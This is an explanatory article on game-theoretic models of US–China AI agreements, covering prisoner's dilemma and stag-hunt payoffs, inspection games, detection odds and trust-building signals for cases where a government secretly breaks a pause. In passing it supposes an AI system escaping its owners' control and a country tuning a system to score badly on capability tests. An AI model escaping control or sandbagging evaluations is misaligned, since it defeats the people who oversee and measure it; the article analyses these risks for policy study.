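# Game-Theoretic Models of International AI Cooperation When a Party May Secretly Defect

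## What situation do these models describe?

Governments that fear an uncontrolled race in artificial intelligence (AI) may agree to slow it down, but each may then gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Economists and political scientists model this problem with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when such an agreement could hold.

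In the simplest case, two countries promise to halt work on frontier AI, the most capable systems anyone can build, and both keep the promise for a few months. Then officials in one country consider training stronger models in a data centre that the other does not know about. If the rival keeps its promise, they gain a lead that could be worth a great deal. If the rival has a hidden data centre of its own, stopping would leave them behind. Continuing looks better either way, and officials on the other side can reason the same way.

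The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than a halt. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments would hold talks by November, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Neither step limits what anyone may build. The models describe a possible future agreement, so there is no track record of AI treaties on which to base them.

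### What the countries might agree to

Under a pause, all work that would make the best systems more capable stops, while safety research continues. The test case in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing hardware, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Secret defection means breaking an agreement while appearing to comply, and during a pause any secret capability research counts. A country could do this research in a hidden building, but it could also relabel the work in a data centre it had declared, because in Gan's model an AI laboratory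 divides the same chips among serving customers, safety research and capability research.

A capability limit lets development continue up to a ceiling. The parties might set the ceiling by what a system can do, or by how much computing power goes into training it. Large training runs stay lawful, so an inspector who spots one has not learned much. Secret defection means crossing the ceiling, for instance by training a stronger system than the country reports, or by tuning a system to do badly on the tests that measure it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model something close to this. Their two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and nobody stops. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily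 relevant mental work.)

In a joint project, the countries build the advanced system together and share the result. A member can defect by running a rival national programme on the side, or by keeping its best people and findings out of the joint one. It can also use what it learns from the joint project to build a system alone, so taking part may give a member the knowledge it needs to defect.

### The two-by-two table

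A game has players, actions and payoffs. The players here are two governments. This is a simplification, because companies build most AI systems, but Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer those companies. Each government can either comply or defect. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player, taking into account everything that player cares about.

Outcomes are uncertain, so each payoff is an expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. For example, the 2.5 that Gan assigns to mutual compliance accounts for a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

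| | Country B complies | Country B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A complies** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **Country A defects** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

A country's payoff is C = 2.5 when both countries comply, T = 3.2 when it defects and the other does not respond, R = 1.0 when both race, and S = 0.6 when it complies while the other defects. Gan chose these figures in November 2026 as illustrations, not measurements, and they serve as the running example from here on. Gan states that no evidence guides two of the main values behind them, what survival is worth to a country and what strategic control is worth on top of that.

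The order of the payoffs is easier to defend than their size. Mutual compliance is better than a mutual race because it carries less risk of catastrophe and avoids spending resources on a race. Defecting while the other country complies is better still for the defector, which takes all the strategic control. The country that complies while the other defects does worst. Its payoff still has some value because it may well survive, but it has no strategic control.

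If B complies, A gets 2.5 by complying and 3.2 by defecting, which is 0.7 more. If B defects, A gets 0.6 by complying and 1.0 by defecting, which is 0.4 more. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is better whatever B does. The table is symmetric, so defection is dominant for B as well. Both countries race and each ends up with 1.0, although each would have had 2.5 if both had complied.

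Checking the cells one at a time gives the same result. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The top-left cell, where both countries comply, fails this test because either country can raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing. In the top-right cell, A complies while B races, and A can raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 by racing too. B can do the same in the bottom-left cell. In the bottom-right cell, where both race, a country that switches to complying on its own drops from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual racing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both countries prefer mutual compliance.

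Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it, as Abraham and colleagues recount. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray.

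This result depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Both countries would still race if the payoffs were 100, 50, 2 and 1. If the order changed so that complying was the best reply to a rival that complies, mutual compliance would also be an equilibrium, and the countries might not race. The sizes of the payoffs start to matter when the rival might detect a defection.

Only the 3.2 in the table depends on secrecy. In the running example, if a country left the pause openly, its rival would restart and both would be in the race, with a payoff of 1.0 each instead of the 2.5 they had before. A government is tempted to defect when it expects the other side to keep complying. That can happen only if the other side doesn't know about the defection or learns of it too late.

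### What a model has to add

A table this small cannot show what each side believes, the chance of detection, the passage of time, or what happens after a defection is discovered.

A government deciding whether to keep a pause cannot see its rival's choice, so modellers represent its belief about that choice as a probability. Suppose A thinks B is as likely to comply as to defect. Complying then has an expected value of 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.55, and defecting has an expected value of 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.10. With these payoffs, defecting has the higher expected value whatever A believes, but under other payoff orders the better choice can depend on that belief. Governments may also disagree about the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list private information and differing perceptions among their model's omissions.

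The next addition is the detection probability, d: the chance that the rival finds a secret defection in time to answer it. It depends on monitoring, which is the gathering of evidence by inspection, intelligence or technical means, and on verification, the judgement from that evidence whether a party is keeping its commitment. Inspectors cannot be everywhere, and a country that knows this can pick its moment. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events. (This is the Dresher of the prisoner's dilemma.)

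The smallest version has two periods, one inspection, and a country that wants to cheat once and can see whether the inspector has come. If the inspector always visits in the same period, the country can cheat safely in the other. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation and −1 for missing one, and the country scores the opposite. Applied here, the general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) has the inspector visit in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the visit for the second. The country cheats in the first period with probability 1/3. Otherwise it waits, and cheats in the second only if the inspector has already visited. The country therefore cheats undetected with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and doesn't cheat with probability 4/9.

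Half-coverage thus prevented a good deal of cheating but caught very little of it. Those proportions depend on the scores and on whether the inspector can commit to the random schedule in advance. In work that von Stengel credits to Michael Maschler in the 1960s, an inspector who can commit does better, because the other side then complies as long as any inspections remain. Dresher's model also assumes that an inspector who is present never misses a violation, whereas real monitoring misses some. Real monitoring also has a false alarm rate, f, which is the chance that a compliant country is reported as cheating.

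The table also leaves out timing. Both countries in it move once and simultaneously, whereas a hidden programme needs months or years to produce a decisive lead. The response window is the time after a secret defection begins during which the other side can still respond effectively. Even accurate evidence may be useless if it arrives after this window closes. Players can also adjust over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every date, from a full stop to a full race, instead of making a single choice. In its pacing equilibrium, tied firms pause while their capability is not too far above a safety threshold, and race beyond that point. A pause that holds early in development could therefore fail later with the same two players.

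Detecting cheating makes no difference unless someone acts on it. In the running example, a country that catches its rival in time gets 0.6 if it stays paused and 1.0 if it restarts, so its threat to restart is believable. With other payoffs it might prefer to stay paused and accept the loss, and a rival that foresaw this would have little to fear from inspectors. Arms controllers met the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. Gan cites a 1989 United States government assessment of how to verify START, the strategic arms treaty with the Soviet Union, in which collecting information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time are separate tasks.

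### Where the models come from

The idea that enemies can have reasons to cooperate came to this field from nuclear strategy. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based their definition of arms control on the common interest of potential enemies in avoiding unwanted war, reducing the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war came. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls theirs the most widely used definition. *The Future of Arms Control* describes military preparations as nonzero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Inspection models followed almost at once. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, date the first phase to roughly 1961 to 1968 and find that it centred on a nuclear test ban, where an inspector could examine only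 some of the seismic events that might be secret explosions. Those early studies handled strategy well but paid less attention to measurement errors. Formal models of an AI race came half a century later and began from a different worry. In the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each competitor can cut safety to raise its chance of finishing first, which pushes the others to do the same. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly while unsafe ones risk a setback. In neither model have the competitors made each other a promise that they could secretly break. Gan's agreement game adds such a promise, and an inspector, to the race.

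## Would each country rather race whatever the other does?

In the running example, each country would rather race whatever the other does, but how tempted a real government is to race depends on what it expects to win by coming first and how much danger it thinks racing creates. Several models derive the four payoffs from assumptions about both. They differ on which game the countries are playing, largely because they assume different levels of danger from one country racing alone.

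### A head start against a shared risk

In the one-shot model by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one of two countries develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller payoff B. If both keep to the baseline pace, or both accelerate, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur a loss c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The model includes no inspection or response, so acceleration goes unanswered, as in the payoff T.

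The four payoffs follow directly:

- C = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

T − C equals (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term, the "racing edge," is what a country gains by improving its odds of coming first. If the racing edge exceeds c, a country does better by accelerating while its rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, a country does worse by accelerating alone.

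Suppose that A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The racing edge is then 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Shared cost | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 20 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | Stag hunt |

With c = 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating while its rival complies. With c = 20, it loses 4, so mutual compliance becomes a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call the second game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. They also call it a coordination game or a trust dilemma.

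The higher c does not remove the bad equilibrium, in which both countries race. A country whose rival is racing gets 40 by racing too and 24 by holding back. The difference, R − S, is 16 in both rows of the table because it equals the racing edge, which does not depend on c. One racer is enough to bring the full loss on everyone, so a second racer adds no danger and only improves its own odds. Even with c = 1,000, each country would race if it expected the other to.

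The result is also sensitive to x, which nobody can observe. If acceleration were more decisive, so that x fell to 0.1, the racing edge would be 32 and a cost of 20 would no longer outweigh it.

### How likely must catastrophe be?

The cost c combines how bad a catastrophe would be with how likely it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, separates the two. If one side wins the race with a system that stays under control, it gets W and the other side gets −W. If anyone builds the system, there is a probability q that control is lost, in which case both sides get −D. If nobody builds it, both get zero.

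A country that builds alone therefore expects (1 − q)W − qD. It would do better to leave the technology alone once this falls below zero, which happens when

q > W/(W + D).

A country does better by racing alone than by joining its rival in holding back only if the risk of losing control is below a threshold. That threshold is 50% if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. With a gain from winning of W = 10 and a loss from losing control of D = 90, a 5% risk gives T = 5 for racing alone, C = 0 when both hold back, R = −4.5 when both race, and S = −14 for holding back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country prefers to race whatever the other does. A 20% risk gives C = 0, T = −10, R = −18 and S = −26, which is a stag hunt, so each country prefers to race only if the other does.

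The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails for AGI unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building an uncontrolled AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so the side that held back has nothing to retaliate with. Under the formula, the 50% threshold holds only if D is no larger than W. The formula has no term for how bad losing would be, because a country whose rival complies will not lose. The fear of losing does make misplaced trust more harmful, so it affects how sure each side must be that the other is complying.

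Two assumptions may make the threshold look too low. One is that a pause is completely safe. If a pause carried the one-in-ten chance of catastrophe that Gan assumes, building alone would add less danger, and the threshold would rise to (W + 0.1D)/(W + D). For D = 9W, that is 19%, nearly twice the original figure.

The other question is whose estimates to use. The essay points out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. But the players in these models are governments, and their ratio of D to W is unknown and may not be large. One reader of the essay replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see racing as a way to live more or less forever instead of dying.

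### Is the race a trust dilemma?

People who favour racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out that view as a payoff table, then disputes it, arguing that racing raises the risk of disaster, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes rivals more likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the premises used to justify racing are reasons against it. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to preserve themselves. From these premises they derive three dangers. First, a nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the data centres before the system is finished. Second, a system able to defeat a superpower's armed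 forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and such an advantage would require very rapid progress, which is when control is hardest. Third, whoever commanded the system would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, which could end liberal democracy in the United States even if the United States won the race.

Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, a stag hunt. (Their printed table gives this game only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Read in the usual order, it makes complying the best choice whatever the rival does.)

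Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a cautious government builds superintelligence anyway. American officials believe there is a 10% chance that their own system would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider these outcomes equally bad, so officials who care only about survival would accept the 10% risk and build. But they do not want superintelligence for its own sake, so they would hold back if an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to 5%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification can work even if it is far from perfect.

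Katzke and Futerman's argument is less convincing for secret defection than for an open race. A rival can attack data centres only if it knows about them. They answer that a project of this size could hardly stay hidden, but then the agreement depends on detection after all. Some of the danger of losing control comes from haste, and a country whose rival really has stopped can take its time. The officials who would gain power at home may not see that as a danger. That leaves the chance of losing control of the system even without haste, and they take no position on how large it is.

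### What if the race has already begun?

A larger catastrophe restrains nobody in the model by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V to the country that deployed it, and otherwise both countries suffer a loss D. In the winner-takes-all version, the payoffs are:

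- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- following: −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying first is better than following when V exceeds I/π, but it is worth more than zero only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a country in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

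When π = 0.8, I = 8 and D = 100, each country wants to deploy first once V passes 10, but deploying first has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 35. At V = 20, the first to deploy expects −12 and the follower expects −20, so each races to deploy first. Doubling D to 200 raises the upper threshold to 60 and leaves the lower one at 10, which widens the range of V in which countries race even though they expect to lose.

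Beliefs about safety can make this worse. Suppose each country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Deploying first then brings an extra benefit of D × (0.8 − 0.7), which Tan calls the saviour premium. With D = 100, the premium is 10, which exceeds the deployment cost of 8. Each country would want to deploy first even if the technology were worth nothing to it, because it would believe it was making the world safer.

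This result is compatible with the stag-hunt models, because Tan compares leading with following, and somebody deploys in both cases. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model, where c drops out of the choice facing a country whose rival is racing. Tan also draws this distinction, noting that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as the default. The model therefore describes a government that has stopped believing in an agreement, and it doesn't show that a government that still believes in one would break it. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could change the calculation, since a leader that knows its rival is far from deployment can weigh the danger again.

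### The case for expecting defection

A harder challenge is the argument that even a government that trusts its rival would cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that a few months' delay could leave a country behind for good. Arms control would be unstable, on this view, because a dash to superintelligence in breach of an agreement, which Aschenbrenner called "breakout", would be too easy and too rewarding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) opposes racing but likewise argues that a state with such an advantage could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy.

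Aschenbrenner's most important point is that any government that understands AI well enough to fear it will also understand what it could gain from it. The threshold W/(W + D) depends only on the ratio of D to W, so if better understanding doubles both, the temptation to build alone stays the same.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the open letters, opinion polls and AI safety summits since 2023 as evidence that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. It concludes that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than most people assume, provided that the other variables stay the same. Aschenbrenner's argument gives a reason to expect that they won't, which weakens this case for a pause.

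The case for racing also rests on speed. If AI systems can do AI research, a modest hidden lead could become decisive before the other side reacts, and being caught after that would not hurt the defector. A lead may also make the defector safer. Aschenbrenner thinks the risks are greatest in a tight race and that every month of lead helps with safety. A secret defector whose rival has stopped is not in a tight race and can use part of its lead for testing. If so, one racer creates less danger than two, and the RAND model's penalty for racing alone is too high.

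Aschenbrenner's comparison with climate treaties is less persuasive. Those treaties have struggled with what he regards as a much easier problem, but they involve nearly every country, and no single government can prevent the harm by restraining itself. An agreement between two AI powers would differ in both respects.

### Can a country gain by exceeding the limit slightly?

The tables so far give each country only two choices, but a country under a capability limit can also exceed it slightly. Governments that fear catastrophe will agree on a lower limit, yet each may still gain by exceeding it. If so, a two-by-two table could show a stag hunt even though the countries still have a reason to cheat.

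A small model can test this. Let x1 and x2 be the capability levels that the two countries reach. The first country's payoff is

u1 = a·x1 − b·x2 − r(x1 + x2)²/2,

and the second country's is the same with x1 and x2 exchanged. Here a is the benefit of a unit of one's own capability, b is the harm from a unit of the rival's, and r sets how quickly the shared danger grows. The sum of the two payoffs is (a − b)(x1 + x2) − r(x1 + x2)². If a is larger than b, the sum is highest when total capability is (a − b)/2r, so that is where two sensible negotiators would put the limit.

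A small increase in a country's capability changes its own payoff at the rate a − r(x1 + x2). At the agreed limit, this rate is a − (a − b)/2 = (a + b)/2, which is positive, so the objection is correct in this model. The rate at the limit does not depend on the danger parameter r, so a higher r lowers the limit without weakening a country's incentive to go slightly over it.

With a = 4, b = 2 and r = 1, the best joint total is 1. Each country stops at 0.5 and gets a payoff of 0.5. The marginal gain from cheating is 3, so secretly adding 0.1 of capability raises the cheater's payoff by about 0.3. If both countries keep adding capability as long as it raises their own payoffs, the total rises to 4 and each ends up with −4. Doubling r halves the agreed total to 0.5, but the marginal gain from cheating is still 3. If b is at least as large as a, the best joint limit is zero, which means a complete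 pause, but a country that secretly starts to build capability still raises its payoff at an initial rate of a.

Fear does reduce the amount of cheating. When r rises from 1 to 2, the most profitable violation falls from 3 units above the limit to 1.5, and the cheater's gain falls from 4.5 to 2.25. A government that expects a fixed penalty if caught would therefore find cheating less worthwhile as the danger grew.

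The conclusion also assumes that danger rises smoothly. Suppose instead that systems suddenly become much harder to control at a known level, and that the countries set their limit just below it. With r = 1, if crossing that level adds an expected loss of more than 4.5 for each side, neither country gains from a violation of any size. Such a limit would be self-enforcing, but only if both governments knew where the level was and agreed about it.

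Smooth risk need not lead to a race if each side can see the other's progress and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can choose any speed, and the equilibria depend on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the model's actual risk. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety progresses at a fraction g of the top development speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), tied firms that start at the safety threshold cannot keep pacing forever in equilibrium. Between that value and (1 − g)α, pacing and permanent racing by both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but permanent racing by both does not. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0.

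In the middle case, a country doesn't benefit from a small violation because its rival sees it and starts racing too. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote the model for companies but think it might apply to the United States and China. A rival can't respond immediately to a secret violation, so the smooth model above is the better guide to what a country would gain from one.

### Deadlock and Chicken

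Two other payoff orders would make this a different problem. In one, Deadlock, R is above C, so each country prefers both racing to both complying. Neither would then gain from an agreement to pause, and a government that signed one might well be planning to cheat. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this order, with T = 2.4, R = 2, C = 1 and S = 0.6. Over the whole race, however, two safe players expect a total of 59, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster. If the risk of disaster is above about 13%, mutual safety is worth more and the race as a whole is no longer a Deadlock.

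Deadlock cannot arise in the RAND model, where C always exceeds R by c. It can arise in the August 2026 essay's model if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth −5 and losing control is worth −90, both sides prefer a mutual race when the chance of losing control is below about 2.7%. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of growth and medicine, and see little danger in it, could hold such views.

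Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In this game, S is above R, so each country prefers to comply if the other races. If the other complies, it prefers to race. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one country races and the other complies.

Models in which one racer brings the full risk cannot produce this game. A country would hold back against a racing rival only if its restraint made the world safer, and in these models the rival already brings the full risk by racing. In the RAND model, S − R is the negative of the racing edge, so S can exceed R only if the edge is negative. T can then exceed C only if c is also negative, which would mean that acceleration benefits the world. Abraham and colleagues suggest another route, in which the slower country is more likely to come first and coming second is worth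 more than coming first. But the racing edge is then the product of two negative numbers, which is positive, so racing is still the better reply to a racing rival.

Chicken becomes possible once a second racer adds danger, a change that Abraham and colleagues list as a possible extension. Let a lone racer cost each side c1 and a two-sided race cost each side c2. Then T − C is the racing edge minus c1, and R − S is the racing edge minus the extra cost c2 − c1. Gan built the running example differently, but its payoffs fit this form exactly, with a racing edge of 1.3, c1 = 0.6 and c2 = 1.5. A lone racer thus creates two-fifths of the cost of a two-sided race. Changing only c1 changes the game:

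| Cost created by a lone racer | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Chicken |
| 0.6 (running example) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 (as much as two racers) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.3 | Stag hunt |

The game is Chicken when c1 is below 0.2, a prisoner's dilemma when it is between 0.2 and 1.3, and a stag hunt when it is higher. The running example would become a stag hunt only if one country racing alone created at least 87% of the cost of a two-sided race. Nobody has measured this percentage, but Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only if it is near the top of the range, while Aschenbrenner's belief that a lead improves safety implies a lower figure.

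In the model by Roussel and colleagues, too, one country racing is less dangerous than two. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while one that pauses and wins has none. A paused country can still win, so "pause" here means something closer to slow, careful development than a halt. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the model's formulas imply that both race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above that, each country pauses even if the other races.

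When countries are unequal, the leader may pause while the follower races. This happens, for example, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader still has a 62% chance of winning if it pauses, and the better odds from racing would not justify the added danger. The follower has little reason to hide its programme, because the leader would stay paused even if it found out.

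## How sure must each side be that the other will comply?

A government in a stag hunt wants to comply if its rival complies and to race if its rival races, so it has to judge how likely compliance is. Let p be the probability that country A gives to B complying. A then expects pC + (1 − p)S from complying and pT + (1 − p)R from racing. Complying is at least as good when

p ≥ (R − S)/((R − S) + (C − T)).

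R − S is what A loses by complying when B races, and C − T is what A loses by racing when B complies. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more confident A must be that B will comply.

The running example has no such threshold, because T is larger than C and racing is better at every p. But if inspections made it harder to defect without a response from the other side, and T fell from 3.2 to 2.0 with the other payoffs unchanged, C − T would be 0.5 and R − S would be 0.4. A should then comply if it thinks B is at least 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, likely to comply.

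Other stag hunts give very different thresholds:

| Payoffs | C − T | R − S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example with T = 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 44% |
| August 2026 essay, 20% risk of losing control | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| RAND model, shared cost of 20 | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| RAND model, shared cost of 160 | 144 | 16 | 10% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 8 | 1 | 11% |

In the RAND model, a country must be at least a certain amount confident that its rival will comply, and this threshold equals the racing edge divided by the shared cost c. A larger c therefore lowers the threshold.

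Katzke and Futerman say that the critical probability falls as the gap between mutual compliance and mutual racing widens. This is true if the gap widens because racing alone has become more dangerous, which lowers T. But if the gains from a pause also go to a country that cheats on it, C and T rise together and the critical probability does not change.

### The safer bet and the better outcome

Mutual compliance and mutual racing are both equilibria in a stag hunt, and both countries prefer mutual compliance. A government with no idea what its rival will do might still race. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a rival equally likely to comply or race. In a symmetric stag hunt, mutual compliance is risk-dominant when the confidence each side needs in the other's compliance is below 50%.

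With T = 2.0, complying is narrowly risk-dominant because at even odds it is worth 1.55 and racing 1.50. If T were 2.2, each country would need to be at least 57% sure that the other would comply, and racing would be risk-dominant, even though both would still get 2.5 from complying together and only 1.0 from racing. Governments don't have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, and much of diplomacy is an attempt to make each side more confident that the other will comply. In Gan's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is good enough to support an agreement.

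B faces the same choice, so A also has to ask how much B trusts A. Suppose each government knows its own T but knows only that its rival's T is between 1.5 and 2.7, with every value equally likely. The other payoffs are those of the running example. One in six possible governments has a T above 2.5 and would cheat even a rival it trusted completely. A government with T = 2.45 would comply if it were at least 89% sure that its rival would too, but it can be at most 83% sure, so it races out of caution. Once every government with a T of 2.45 or more races, the others can be at most 79% sure of a rival. A government with T = 2.4 needs to be 80% sure, so it races too. The same reasoning continues down to T = 2.3, where it stops. By then a third of possible governments race, and half of those would have complied with a rival they could trust.

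If the range is slightly wider, from 1.5 to 2.8, the share of governments that would cheat even if they trusted their rival rises only from 17% to 23%. But the reasoning now continues until every government races.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in such conflicts. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, misperception comes from observing its actions imperfectly, and misunderstanding concerns beliefs about beliefs. In the example above, a modest amount of mistrust does harm mainly because each side fears that the other mistrusts it.

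Racing is a rational response to a rival that one expects to race. Two governments would therefore need to know more than that the other is rational before they could trust an agreement, contrary to one of Katzke and Futerman's suggestions. Each would also have to believe that the other expects it to comply. Katzke and Futerman suggest, more plausibly, that inspections could supply some initial trust, which would then grow as each side saw the other keep the treaty.

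### Which gestures build trust?

Offensive realists in international relations think that states can almost never learn enough about each other's intentions and must assume the worst. If they are right, p stays near zero, below every threshold in the table. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks to cooperate.

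The best-known version of the argument is in the 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) restates and tests the book's model. In the model, each state knows its own type but not the other's. A benign state has stag-hunt payoffs and wants to cooperate if the other does, while a hostile state has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs and wants to exploit the other's cooperation. Trust is the probability that the other state is benign. The states play twice, and each sees the other's first move before making its second. First-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a factor α, so α measures how much is at stake in the first round relative to the second.

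In the running example, let a benign government have T = 2.0 and a hostile one T = 3.2, and let trust be 30%, too low for a benign government to join a pause straight away. Suppose complying in the first round would convince the rival. A benign government would then have a 30% chance of getting 2.5 from the pause instead of 1.0, an average gain of 0.45. A hostile government would have a 30% chance of getting 3.2 instead of 1.0, an average gain of 0.66.

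Against these gains, each government sets what it gives up by complying in the first round:

| Stakes of the gesture, relative to the pause | Cost to a benign government | Cost to a hostile government | Who makes the gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.245 | Both |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.98 | Only the benign government |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.96 | Neither |

The low-stakes gesture doesn't show that a government is benign, because a hostile one would also make it, accepting a small loss for a chance to cheat later. The highest-stakes gesture is too risky even for a benign government. Only gestures with about 1.35 to 3.5 times the stakes of the pause distinguish the two types.

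This makes it hard to start small, since the opening gesture has to matter more than the agreement. Kydd was more hopeful, arguing that a suitable gesture exists however little trust there is. That is true with Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, because a hostile state gains no more from fooling a benign one than two benign states gain from cooperating. In the running example, the hostile government gains more (2.2 against 1.5), and when trust is below about 11.5%, no gesture can distinguish a hostile government from a benign one.

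A government that plans to defect can easily publish safety research or promise to hold back, and it can open a declared data centre to visitors if it has an undeclared one. Giving up a large share of its advanced chips is a better signal, because a government that plans a hidden programme needs them more than one that doesn't. The 2005 book explains the end of the Cold War in a similar way: Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe, many of them unilateral, were steps an expansionist leader would not have taken, and in time they persuaded even very suspicious observers.

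A signal can also change what a state would do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that privately knows whether it would use a decisive AI advantage to violate another's sovereignty. The state's gain from a violation depends on both its type and its earlier signal, so a suitable signal could make violation less tempting.

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. A cooperative first move was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the first-round stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts.

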